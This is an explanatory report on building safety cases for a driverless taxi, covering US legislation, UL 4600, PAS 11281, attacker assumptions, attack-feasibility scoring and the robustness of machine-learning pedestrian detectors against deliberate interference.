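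### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) is a five-year, $580 billion highway bill with a part on driverless trucks. It adopts SAE's vocabulary for driving automation and would set up a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Covington (2026), a law firm's overview of vehicle regulation, the bill does not direct NHTSA to create a similar framework for other vehicles, so it would not cover the taxi.

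The BUILD America 250 Act describes the safety case in wording close to that of H.R. 7390, with claims, arguments and evidence, but it requires a comparison with human drivers. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the manufacturer must show that the automated truck "will provide an equivalent or greater level of safety as" a truck with a human driver. The case must cover the hardware and software, the operational design domain and the engineering methodology, and include a cybersecurity plan. Sidley's summary does not mention deceived sensors.

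A comparison with human drivers gives the manufacturer a definite target against which to measure the effect of deliberate interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-driven trucks have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles and that the automated truck has 7 from ordinary causes. If the comparison is of total crashes, the manufacturer can claim that its truck does no worse than human drivers as long as interference adds no more than 3. It therefore needs to estimate how many crashes interference adds. Crash records can supply part of that estimate, since people throw bricks at human drivers too, but they don't cover interference that may affect only automated trucks, such as a sticker that makes camera software misread a sign but may not confuse a person.

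UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600 and so has an interest in its use, recommends the standard as a way to build the safety case that the bill requires. It cites the trucking company Gatik as a developer that already bases its safety case on UL 4600. A truck manufacturer that followed the standard would have to address physical attacks, because they fall within its scope, even if the law mentioned only cybersecurity. The organisation's own example of a sensor problem, however, is a covering of mud, which it does not describe as deliberate.

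The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 21 May 2026 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026), but House leaders never brought it to a full vote. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicts that Congress will extend the existing highway law again and leave the matter to the next Congress. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee in the new Congress, has said the next round of talks will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). Campaigners want him to abandon the bill, partly because they believe it would speed untested autonomous vehicles onto the roads. The trucking provisions therefore have a better chance of returning than those of H.R. 7390, though nobody has promised to keep the safety case.

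### The UN regulation and a comparison of the texts

WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, announced on 24 June 2026 that it had approved a global technical regulation on automated driving. Covington describes it as an attempt to harmonise performance requirements and assessment methods. The US delegation supported the regulation, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA makes its own rule.

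The standards and bills with known safety-case provisions compare as follows.

| Text | Is a safety case required? | Must security be inside it? | Does it name physical deception of sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Yes, for developers who claim to conform | Yes, through a Security Plan whose details are out of scope | Not in those words, but the scope includes physical attacks and misleading sensor data |
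| ISO/TS 5083 | It defines one; use of the specification is voluntary | Cybersecurity is included, according to Mudunuri and colleagues | No mention in their abstract |
| H.R. 7390, as introduced | Yes, if enacted | Yes in intention, as a description of a cybersecurity plan, but the cross-reference is wrong | No |
| H.R. 7390, substitute | Yes, if adopted and enacted | Yes, as a description of a cybersecurity plan | No |
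| BUILD America 250 Act | Yes, for automated trucks, if enacted | Yes, as a cybersecurity plan | No mention in the summary by Sidley |

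## How are safety and security joined in one argument?

The bills before Congress would put a cybersecurity plan in the safety case, but a manufacturer could add one without changing any claim about pedestrians. Security-informed safety, a more demanding approach, counts malicious acts among the causes of the hazards that the safety case must address, so security affects the safety claims.

### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

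*Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues that engineers can no longer treat safety and security as separate disciplines. It describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. A safety engineer tries to stop the taxi from hitting people, a security engineer tries to stop people from tampering with the taxi, and the object beside the crossing is a problem for both.

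Taken literally, the slogan is too strong, because a taxi company with a badly protected customer database is insecure but its taxis may still drive safely. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this by dividing the claim "System is safe and secure" into issues of safety only, security only, and both.

The thesis is easier to defend for the shared issues, and when it is read as a claim about the argument more than about the vehicle. If an attacker could make a safety claim false and the developer has not considered attackers, the evidence does not support the claim, even if nobody ever attacks. The British government's National Protective Security Authority takes this view in *Security-informed safety*, which calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security.

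### What malicious causes change

Most of the hazards are the same whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. A taxi that fails to stop for a pedestrian is dangerous whether fog or a person hid the pedestrian. But deliberate interference changes how likely a hazard is. An engineer might dismiss an accident as too unlikely to consider because it needs three unrelated faults at the same moment, but an attacker can cause all three at once.

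Bloomfield and colleagues went claim by claim through an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. Several of the changes they propose would also apply to the taxi:

- **The environment.** Safety cases often leave this implicit. The developer now has to describe the threats, including the attackers and their resources.
- **The future.** A claim that the device will stay safe normally covers events like component failures. It must now cover attackers who improve, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment.
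- **Confidentiality.** The developer needs a new claim that the system does not leak information that makes a successful attack much more likely. A stolen copy of the taxi's pedestrian detector, for example, would let someone test objects against it at home.
- **The evidence.** Safety standards already ask developers to justify their trust in software tools. The developer must now also consider that a tool might insert malicious code or deliberately leave a finding out of its report.

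They conclude that a significant portion of the safety case will have to address security explicitly, and that the design will sometimes have to change. Their example is only an outline, so it shows where security enters the argument more clearly than it shows how much work this takes.

### PAS 11281

BSI turned the approach into recommendations for road vehicles in PAS 11281, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018). Bloomfield and Stroud were two of its four technical authors, all from Adelard. BSI can produce a PAS, or publicly available specification, quickly, but it does not have the status of a British Standard. PAS 11281 is a code of practice, so its recommendations use "should", and a company that claims to comply must be able to justify any departure from them.

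PAS 11281 overlaps with ISO/SAE 21434 but has a different purpose. Stroud explains in *PAS 11281* that ISO/SAE 21434 provides a general framework for managing risk and covers financial, operational and privacy threats as well as safety. PAS 11281 covers only safety but gives specific advice on protective measures.

Some of BSI's advice applies directly to perception. It recommends that safety should not depend on any single component working correctly, or on the availability of an outside service such as satellite positioning, which attackers can jam. The vehicle should also detect unusual behaviour that might indicate a compromise and respond in proportion to the problem, for example by requesting maintenance, switching to a fallback mode or bringing itself to a state of minimal risk.

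Engineers often argue that adding a second sensor or barrier makes a system safer because both will rarely fail together. BSI also warns that this is not guaranteed if one attacker can reach both, and that each added component is another possible target. The net safety gain from redundancy may then be "reduced or minimal".

It is less clear whether the 2018 edition covers the object beside the crossing. BSI defines an attack as an attempt to "circumvent a security measure", and a public pavement has no security measure to circumvent. But it defines security more broadly, as relative freedom from harm caused by deliberate, hostile or malicious acts, which would include placing the object there.

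The revised edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), came out on 7 April 2026 and is a better fit. BSI describes it as covering cyber, cyber-physical and physical security risks. A scope text in BSI's shop presumably belongs to this edition, since its wording differs from the 2018 version. BSI explains in a note that the text treats a computer-vision system reading a road sign as communication between the vehicle and the outside world. A stop sign with a sticker on it is then a corrupted message, but the object beside the crossing carries no message and fits more naturally under physical security risks.

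### The seven-step risk assessment

A developer needs a way to find the malicious causes before arguing about them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), from the British and Japanese TIGARS project, sets out a seven-step process for this.

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and agree on the scope of the assessment.
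2. Collect existing analyses, such as a safety case, and define who might attack and how.
3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them and record the trade-offs.
4. Study the architecture for hazards, their causes, vulnerabilities and existing protections.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability they require and the harm they could do.
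7. Review the defences and the uncertainties, check the assumptions about attackers and add protections where necessary.

An earlier version in the 2013 paper had eight steps, none of them devoted to conflicts between safety and security. The addition is important because a security measure that works as designed can still endanger people.

### A hazard study of a golf cart

The TIGARS team applied step 4 to its test vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private property. They used a hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which a team examines each connection in a design, using short prompts called guidewords to consider how the data on it might deviate from what the designer intended.

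Adelard's security-informed version of the method adds security guidewords and brings security experts into the team. For the golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues used a standard set of guidewords for data flow and data values, and included malicious acts among the possible causes. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge, since anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise attacks on it. They concentrated on three interfaces around object detection and fusion, where the machine-learning components were.

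One row of their hazard log covers the object detector's input images. The guideword is "no action", meaning that no image arrives from the camera. The team listed two causes, hardware failure and lens tampering, either of which could lead to the same hazard, an unnecessary emergency stop. The existing protections were a cross-check against the lidar and checks before each test. The team recommended adding diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality. A conventional safety study might well have produced the dead-feed diagnostic, but the image-quality diagnostic is more useful against tampering because a camera with a smeared lens still sends images.

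The team concluded that attackers who could change the inputs or outputs of the machine-learning components posed a credible threat to them. The other components were vulnerable too. Falsified data sent to the planner could make the cart crash into obstacles that its lidar had detected, or trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as while the cart was crossing a junction.

The project's laboratory tests of the same cart make two of these results more worrying. In one test, the lidar missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly, even though the lidar was the hazard log's cross-check for the camera. A single brake signal also forced the cart to a complete stop, even if the reason for braking had gone. The team proposed that the cart should react only after several consecutive signals. This would prevent stops caused by a stray reading, but an attacker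 who kept a phantom in view for long enough could still force a stop. It would also delay braking in real emergencies, when a taxi at 50 km/h covers another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second it waits.

The golf cart was a research vehicle not developed to automotive standards, and the team expected commercial vehicles to be better protected. The Hazop examined the design rather than testing attacks, so it showed how the cart could go wrong but not how often an attacker would succeed.

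### Three ways to structure the argument

Engineers have little guidance on what to do with such findings. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), there are principles for combining safety and security but little advice on how to structure a joint argument. Three structures are possible.

In a **merged case**, the developer writes a single argument in which hostile and accidental causes appear under the same claims, as in the 2013 outline. A claim that the taxi detects pedestrians then has to hold against both fog and sabotage. The main advantage is that contradictions are easier to find, because the same reader sees the safety claim and the security measure that affects it. But safety cases can already run to thousands of pages, and a merged one needs authors and reviewers who understand both subjects. It is also difficult to keep confidential. Safety engineers usually share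 what they know about hazards, while a document listing the taxi's weak points would help an attacker and becomes harder to protect as more people need to read it.

With **two linked cases**, the safety and security teams each write their own argument and state what they need from the other. For example, the safety team might rely on the security team to ensure that nobody can replace the detector's software unnoticed, while the security team relies on the taxi being able to stop safely after an alarm. Each team keeps its own methods, and the developer can restrict access to the security case. This suits current practice because, as BSI notes, the two disciplines follow different processes and need points to exchange concerns and agree on protections.

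Linked cases fail when the stated interface omits something. In Menon and Vidalis's example, a security breach defeats the separation between safety-critical software and other software. If the safety team never tells the security team that the safety argument depends on this separation, the security team has no particular reason to protect it. The interface could similarly omit the object beside the crossing.

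**A security case as evidence.** The developer writes a separate security case, perhaps the one that ISO/SAE 21434 requires, and cites its conclusion in the safety case like a test report. This approach takes the least work and is reasonable for a narrow question, such as whether the taxi accepts only genuine software updates. But "acceptably secure" may mean that the company can tolerate the financial loss, which is irrelevant to a pedestrian's safety. Information also flows only from the security case to the safety case, so the security team may never learn that one of its measures is hazardous.

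Suppose the security team programs the taxi to stop immediately whenever it detects a possible intrusion. A stationary taxi is hard to misuse, but stopping is dangerous if the taxi is on a railway crossing. In a merged case, the rule would appear beside the claim about stopping in a safe place, where a reviewer should notice the conflict. In linked cases, somebody would notice it only if the interface specified where the taxi may stop. In the third structure, the security case would list the immediate stop as a successful response, and the safety case would include that result as evidence of safety.

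BSI illustrates the same problem with a lock that stays shut when it fails, which keeps intruders out but traps people in a fire. It says developers must not weaken safety requirements for the sake of security. Under this principle, the taxi on the railway crossing should first drive clear. The principle is less helpful when both options raise safety concerns. For example, if the taxi keeps driving after a real intrusion, the intruder may steer it into someone. In 2025, an SCSC working group was still considering the trade-off between safety and security risks.

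The merged structure seems best for interference with perception, because the same sensors, software and tests are involved whether the vehicle misses a pedestrian through an attack or by accident. The developer could still keep subjects such as encryption keys in a separate security case with a stated interface. This preference rests more on reasoning than on experience, as Bloomfield and colleagues called security-informed safety cases "still novel" in 2020.

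### What manufacturers were doing

A security assurance case has the same structure as a safety case, but its claims are about security. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) examines what two large Swedish manufacturers, one of cars and one of trucks, needed from such cases. The study had 28 participants, including security engineers, safety experts and a lawyer.

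A review of earlier research found very little use of security assurance cases in the automotive industry. In one of the few related papers, researchers graded security test results by severity so that the results could serve as evidence, but they gave no complete example of how the results supported a claim. Another paper presented a tool for maintaining both safety and security cases, but its example covered only safety.

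The manufacturers' interest came partly from new rules. Mohamad and colleagues found explicit references to a security case in the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 and in an older SAE guidebook. The 2017 version of the SELF DRIVE Act referred to one only implicitly, by requiring a cybersecurity plan. The researchers suggest that a manufacturer could use a security case to show that it meets this requirement. The case would also supply an argument, which the 2026 bill does not require.

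A later thesis, *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021), reports thirteen ways a manufacturer's staff might use a security case over the whole life of a vehicle. Researchers had already proposed many methods for writing one, but none considered the constraints of the automotive industry, and little had been written about checking the quality of the finished case. Mohamad and colleagues therefore developed their own method, CASCADE, which starts from the assets that need protection. Security experts at one large manufacturer judged it suitable for the company's development process.

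Starting from assets works well for things like software and encryption keys. It may work less well for the object beside the crossing, which doesn't tamper with any asset in the taxi, unless the developer lists correct perception as an asset.

These studies are a poor guide to practice today. They cover two companies from one country, and some of the researchers worked for those companies. They also predate the final version of ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which, according to Stroud, has been mandatory for all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. Security cases have probably become more common as a result, but manufacturers may not have joined them to their safety cases.

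### The taxi's argument

The original claim, that the taxi detects a pedestrian at a crossing early enough to stop, is too strong unless the developer assumes that nobody has set up the scene to deceive it. Without that assumption, the developer needs a top claim about risk: in daylight, at up to 50 km/h on mapped city streets, the taxi poses an acceptable risk to pedestrians at crossings, even if someone deliberately interferes with its perception. An attacker assumption attached to this claim limits which attackers it covers.

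Three smaller claims support it. The risk from ordinary causes, the risk from deliberate interference, and the risk that the taxi's own security measures create must each be low enough for their total to be acceptable. The third claim covers the taxi that stops on a railway crossing. The second rests on five leaf claims, each with its own evidence:

1. **Prevent.** Few people can interfere with the taxi's perception in the first place. The evidence might be tests of the sensor housings and of the controls that keep the detector's software confidential.
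2. **Detect.** The taxi quickly recognises that its perception has become unreliable. The evidence might be trials with covered lenses and jammed radar.
3. **Tolerate.** If the camera software misses the pedestrian, the other sensors find the person in time. The evidence might be track tests with the camera's detections switched off.
4. **Respond.** Once the taxi recognises the problem, it slows down or stops where this adds little risk. The evidence might be simulations of stops throughout the service area.
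5. **Recover.** The operator removes the cause, warns the rest of the fleet and checks the taxi before it carries passengers again. The evidence might be records of exercises.

This looks like five layers of protection, but the layers are not equally useful against every attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prevention stops half of all attempts (p = 0.5) and that the other sensors find 99% of the pedestrians whom the camera software misses (t = 0.99). The taxi recognises the problem in 90% of cases (d = 0.9), and its response then avoids a collision in 90% of those (r = 0.9). If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attempt ends in a collision is

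(1 − p) × (1 − t) × (1 − d × r) = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.00095,

or about one in 1,050.

For the object beside the crossing, p is 0 because the developer does not control the pavement. The camera is working and its images look normal, so the taxi may not recognise any problem, and d is also 0. The probability rises to 0.01. If the object also hides the pedestrian from the other sensors half the time, t falls to 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.5. No improvement to the taxi's response would change this result, because the taxi responds only to problems it has recognised. Recovery is not in the formula because it limits how many taxis encounter the object. It also cannot begin until somebody notices the problem, which may be after the first collision.

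The argument is therefore weakest at detection. If detection fails, so does response, and the case for the pedestrian's safety then depends almost entirely on the other sensors. A reviewer could raise this as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim. More tests with the camera's detections switched off would not answer it, because they measure how well the other sensors work when only the camera software fails, and the attacker can choose an object that affects several sensors at once.

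The developer can strengthen the argument with a measure that does not require the taxi to recognise an attack, such as slowing to 30 km/h before every crossing on its map. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the taxi needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 from 30 km/h. The sensors then have another 13 metres to detect the pedestrian, and if they never do, the taxi at least hits the person at a lower speed. However, every passenger's journey is slower, even when nobody has put anything beside the crossing.

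## How are attacker assumptions and excluded threats stated?

The safety case's top claim is that the taxi poses an acceptable risk to pedestrians even if someone deliberately interferes with its perception. No vehicle could meet that claim against every attacker. A team with a year, a laboratory and a stolen copy of the detector would probably find a way to hide a pedestrian from it. The developer therefore has to add an attacker assumption, which states what the developer assumes an attacker knows, has and can do.

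### Why a claim of resilience needs an attacker

Suppose a developer claims that "the lidar resists spoofing" because engineers fired laser pulses at it from the kerb for a day without producing a phantom car. The test is reasonable evidence that the lidar would resist a student with a hobby laser, but weak evidence that it would resist a team that knows the timing of its pulses. Until the developer specifies the attacker, a reader can't assess the statement as true or false, so it doesn't yet qualify as a claim under Adelard's rule.

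A precise success rate has the same problem. In the taxi's argument, an object that fools only the camera software leads to a collision in 1 in 100 attempts. But if someone leaves the object beside the crossing, every taxi that passes while a pedestrian is stepping out is another attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one collision in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With no change in the taxi's performance, a more persistent attacker can raise this probability from 1% for one attempt to 50% for 69 and 95% for 300.

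### What the assumption has to fix

The developer should settle eight things about the attacker:

- Goal: a person who wants to hold up traffic only needs the taxi to brake for a phantom, while a person who wants to injure someone needs a missed detection at the right moment.
- Knowledge of the system: this could be published research, a copy of the detector's software or an engineer's memory of which tests went badly.
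- Equipment: an egg, a laser, or a lidar of the same model to practise on.
- Access: whether the attacker can touch the taxi, ride in it or work at the depot.
- Time: both for preparation and at the scene.
- Distance: at 50 km/h the taxi covers almost 14 metres a second, so a laser that works from 40 metres away has nearly three seconds to act as the taxi approaches, and one that works from 10 metres has 0.7 seconds.
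- Number of attempts, including those made by an object that stays in place.
- Whether the attacker adapts, by watching how the taxi reacts and changing the attack.

Attacker assumptions can be quite specific. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which is about the misuse of AI models, discusses another report that describes attackers by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. One of that report's profiles is a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. A developer could hire someone who fits this profile and see how far they got. For the taxi, the profile would also need to specify a distance and a number of attempts.

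### Capability levels

Writing out eight elements for every possible attacker is tedious, so engineers often sort attackers into levels. In the TIGARS guidance, Bloomfield and colleagues tell assessors to adapt generic capability levels to their own system, but they don't list any. A full set appears in an earlier railway study that the guidance cites. Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues (2016), in *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective*, assessed a European train-control system planned for Britain's railways against five levels:

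| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| A | Has no access to the system, for example an unskilled person running attack software that others wrote |
| B | Has physical access but no special training, for example an engineer who plugs in a maintenance console without permission |
| C | Has a basic understanding of security, uses public information and unmodified specialist tools, and can influence insiders with routine skills |
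| D | Is a security expert who also has proprietary information, customised tools, equipment for trials and influence over knowledgeable insiders |
| E | Is a security expert who can also invent equipment, build large test beds, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders |

Usually only nation states have level E capabilities. The expert attacker that the TIGARS team assumed for its golf cart seems closest to level D. The team assumed such an attacker because anyone can buy the vehicle. That reason is less persuasive for a taxi that the company never sells, though an attacker could still ride in one, film it and buy similar sensors.

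The lower levels also fit a taxi poorly. Railway equipment is often kept in locked rooms, so physical access separates level B from level A. On a city street, anyone can physically reach the taxi's sensors.

An attacker level means little unless the safety case names its scale. In the 2018 edition of PAS 11281, BSI refers to a British government scale from 1 to 5. Level 4 is "significant", such as a well-organised criminal group that can spend several person-weeks on one system. Level 5 is "formidable", such as a hostile state that can spend several person-years. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) uses seven tiers for attacks on space systems, and the fourth is insiders. A claim of resilience "up to level 4" could therefore refer to a criminal group on one scale or an insider on the other.

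BSI suggests that a developer might design a system to withstand attacks up to a chosen level, presume that it cannot prevent stronger ones, and rely on resilience and incident management to keep people safe when those happen. The safety case then still covers the strongest attackers. This agrees with UL 4600's rule that a developer must argue about whatever it excludes.

### Attack potential, with two attacks scored

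Another method rates the attack instead of the person. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that under ISO/SAE 21434, an engineer rates the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. An attack that takes little effort has high feasibility. One way to measure effort is attack potential, which has five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. According to documentation from the software vendor No Magic, the engineer scores each factor based on another standard, ISO/IEC 18045, and adds up the scores.

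The table below applies the five factors, in words, to two attacks on the taxi. In the first, someone throws an egg at a camera window, and in the second, an object hides a pedestrian from both the cameras and the lidar. The last column covers someone who receives a finished copy of that object. The entries are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Factor | Throwing an egg | Designing the object | Using a finished copy |
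|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Seconds | Months | Minutes |
| Expertise | None | Machine learning and lidar | None |
| Knowledge of the taxi | Where the camera is | How it combines its sensors | Where it drives |
| Window of opportunity | Any red light | Any crossing on a known route | Any crossing on a known route |
| Equipment | An egg | Similar sensors, computers and a workshop | The object |
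| Feasibility | High | Low or very low | High |

Almost all the difficulty of the second attack is in designing it. If the developer rates the attack once, as if one person did everything, the result is "low" and the attack may drop out of the safety case. But the designer could give copies to people with no skill, much as the railway study's level A includes people who run other people's software. The developer should therefore rate the design and the use separately.

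Feasibility also differs from risk. The egg is easy to throw, but the taxi has a good chance of detecting a covered lens, whereas it may never detect a problem caused by the object, which is hard to make. The rating doesn't estimate how often people will try either attack. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software company itemis, explains that the method measures what an attack requires of the attacker and doesn't use probabilities of occurrence, because attackers "choose the path with the least effort".

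To argue that the total risk is acceptable, the developer needs to estimate how often attacks will happen. In the railway study, Bloomfield and colleagues left this to government agencies, which would normally evaluate how capable particular attackers are and how often they are likely to attack. A taxi company can't count on an intelligence assessment of people who might throw eggs at its cars. BSI recommends working with government bodies and industry groups to learn about current threats. This would help, but the resulting estimate of attack frequency is likely to be a rough range.

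The railway team graded each attack scenario separately on criteria such as the access and sophistication required, the scale of the effect and the difficulty of defending against it. It chose not to combine the grades into a weighted average, which it considered too simplistic. Keeping them separate made it easier to see that remote attacks needed little sophistication and could spread widely but were relatively easy to mitigate, while attacks that required local access were harder both to spread and to mitigate. Both attacks on the taxi are local, so the developer shouldn't assume that their limited scale makes them easier to mitigate.

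### Four grounds for exclusion

Developers can give several reasons for leaving an attack out of the design. Each is sound in some cases but can also hide a gap.

**The attack is too difficult.** This is a good reason to exclude an attack when a much easier one does the same harm, because attackers will probably prefer the easier one and the developer has to deal with that one anyway, but it is a poor one when no easier attack can do the same thing. The developer should identify what makes the attack difficult. If the obstacle is a secret, such as the detector's software, one leak removes it. If it is equipment, the price may fall. BSI warns that a newly released tool can put an attack within reach of less capable people, so any exclusion based on difficulty needs a date and a review.

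A threat may be excluded because it would harm a human driver just as much. A heavy branch across the road, for example, endangers everybody, so it seems unfair to expect more of the taxi. This reasoning works for a claim that the taxi is at least as safe as a human driver, since a danger common to both doesn't affect the comparison. It works less well for a claim that the risk is acceptable, because a pedestrian hit by the taxi is just as badly injured even if a human driver would also have hit them.

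The developer also has to show that the harm is equal. That claim fails for the object beside the crossing, because a human driver would see the pedestrian. A bright light might dazzle both a driver and a camera, but the developer would need a trial with drivers to show this. The comparison also depends on how often attacks happen. Somebody may attack a taxi precisely because it has no driver, and an object that deceives one taxi will probably deceive every other taxi with the same software.

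Interfering with a vehicle can be a crime, and a company can't arrest anyone, so the police have a role. But they usually arrive after the event, and the eggings in Denver went on for months. An arrest reduces the number of future attacks but doesn't protect a pedestrian who is in front of the taxi during one.

In Britain's nuclear industry, the government and site operators divide responsibility for defeating attackers. *The Threat* (2022), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes the "design basis threat", a government document that sets out what attackers can do. The government takes primary responsibility for defeating attackers above a stated capability, and the site operator must defeat the rest. The operator's security plan must still consider how to limit the effects of attacks that are the government's responsibility. The design basis threat is classified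 as secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dividing line is in the right place.

A robotaxi developer who relies on the police should be able to point to a similar commitment by the state, but there doesn't appear to be one. BSI makes jamming the designer's responsibility, recommending that a system stay safe while it receives malicious signals. It mentions law-enforcement agencies as partners for sharing good engineering practice, which is a much smaller role than taking responsibility for the risk.

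A safety case may exclude a threat because another standard covers it. For example, the developer can leave the protection of software updates to ISO/SAE 21434 if the security team has done that work and the safety case cites the result. But ISO/SAE 21434 is a general framework, and Stroud points out that its scope excludes the wider system of roads and services around the vehicle. A certificate of conformity could show that the company followed a sound process for managing risk without showing that anyone had tested the lidar against false pulses. Before relying on another standard, the developer should check that its scope includes the particular attack, and then find the test or analysis that addresses that attack for this taxi.

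### A machinery standard with the opposite boundary

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) is a related technical specification on how security threats can undermine a machine's safety controls. It concentrates on intentional malicious actions, but excludes some that a developer worried about sabotage might expect it to cover. It excludes intentional manipulation of the hardware, such as rewiring a control system or exchanging its components, and foreseeable misuse in which someone physically bypasses the controls. It also leaves the security design of individual devices to other standards.

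IEC includes a clause on attacks through a direct physical connection, so it seems to cover a person who plugs a laptop into the machine but not one who cuts a wire. UL 4600 does nearly the reverse, covering physical attacks but leaving most details of information security to other documents.

IEC's exclusion is easier to defend in a factory than on a street. A factory employer controls who gets near the machine and can discipline a worker who bypasses a guard, but nobody controls who gets near a taxi at a red light. If a company adapted a driverless warehouse truck for the street and kept its old security analysis, the word "malicious" in the scope might reassure a reviewer even though the analysis never considered someone tearing off a sensor.

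### A poor assumption and a good one

A poor attacker assumption for the taxi might read: "Sophisticated attacks on perception are outside the scope of this safety case." The assumption doesn't define "sophisticated", so the developer can call any successful attack sophisticated and leave the safety case unchanged, and nothing that happens on the road could show the assumption to be false.

A better version, with invented figures, covers interference from outside the taxi:

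- Up to three people work together to make a taxi hit a pedestrian at a crossing.
- They know everything published about the taxi and whatever they can learn by riding in it. They have no copy of the detector's software and no help from employees.
- They have $10,000 for equipment, including cameras and lidars of the same models, and three months to prepare.
- They stay on public ground, at any distance from the taxi, and don't touch it. The safety case deals with people who damage the taxi under a separate assumption.
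- They can leave an object beside a crossing for up to 300 attempts, meaning 300 occasions when a taxi approaches as a pedestrian steps out, and can change the object between attempts.
- Against stronger attackers, the developer relies on the taxi slowing to 30 km/h before every mapped crossing and on the operator's ability to suspend service in a street.
- The assumption is false if anyone finds a copy of the detector's software outside the company, or if the operator finds an object that has been in place for more than 300 attempts.

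To check for the last item, the company has to search for leaked software and inspect the crossings often enough that an object can't stay longer than the assumption allows. If the company won't pay for those inspections, it has no basis for the figure of 300 and should choose a higher one.

The figure also shows how much the developer has to prove. If 1 attempt in 100 causes a collision, an object that stays in place for 300 attempts will almost certainly cause one. To keep the probability of any collision below 5%, the developer needs evidence that no more than about 1 attempt in 5,850 succeeds, and that doesn't account for attackers improving the object as they learn from each attempt. Alternatively, the operator could keep the probability just under 5% without changing the taxi by removing the object after five attempts.

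## What can be claimed about a machine-learning perception component?

Much of the evidence that at most about 1 attempt in 5,850 succeeds must be about the taxi's pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled images. The network has no written rules for recognising a pedestrian that an engineer could check for mistakes. The developer therefore has to make claims about its output over some range of inputs, and these claims are of little use if the range is wrong.

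### A formal definition of robustness

Let x be a camera image, y the correct answer for it (for example, a box around the pedestrian) and f the detector. Let A(x) be the set of altered images that the attacker can make the camera record instead of x. The detector is robust at x if

f(x′) is correct for every x′ in A(x).

One failure anywhere in the set makes the claim false, because the attacker needs only one. The set must include only cases where the pedestrian stays in view, because no camera software can find a person behind a solid board. The developer needs a different defence against a blocked view, such as a lower speed.

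Ordinary testing estimates the expected loss, E[L(f(x), y)], where L is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct detection, and E is the average over the images that the taxi meets in normal driving. The matching measure under attack is the worst-case expected loss:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ in A(x).

For each image, the attacker makes the most damaging change available, and the developer averages the results. Suppose an attacker owns 50 objects, each of which causes a miss in 1% of scenes, independently of the others. Picking an object at random succeeds in 1% of scenes, but picking the best object for each scene succeeds in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of them. A test with randomly chosen objects would therefore understate the success rate of an attacker who can choose by a factor of about 40.

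If an object stays beside the crossing, the attacker chooses it only once and it appears in many scenes. The developer should then average the loss over the scenes for each object and take the highest average. The result can't exceed the worst-case expected loss, and in this example it is only 1%. The real figure could be much higher, though, because a skilled attacker would design one object to work in as many scenes as possible. The choice between the two measures depends on whether the attacker assumption allows people to change the object between attempts.

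Some evidence that engineers describe as robustness doesn't show that a component's output is correct. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines local robustness as a region around an input in which the network's output stays the same. A detector that misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every altered version meets this definition, even though its output is wrong.

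### Small pixel changes and objects on a street

Mathematical proofs of robustness often cover the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount, ε. This set is convenient because a computer can analyse it without identifying what the image shows. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can infer little about how the network will perform in rain from a proof that covers pixel changes of less than 0.06.

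It is even less informative about the object beside the crossing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A black panel in front of a white wall changes the pixels it covers by nearly the whole range, so it is outside the small-change set. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a high-definition frame has over 6 million values. A panel measuring 100 by 200 pixels would alter 60,000 of them, or about 1%. The set does contain images in which every pixel has shifted slightly, including those showing the sky, but nobody standing on the pavement could cause such a change.

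The panel also grows in the image as the taxi approaches, looks different at noon and at dusk, and reflects the lidar's pulses. A more suitable set starts from the object:

A(x) = all images R(x, o, p, w), for o in O, p in P and w in W.

Here O contains the objects the assumed attackers could make, P the places where they could put them, and W the lighting and weather in the ODD. R produces the image the camera would record with that object in the scene. The developer can take O and P from the attacker assumption, which already limits the attackers' money, time and access.

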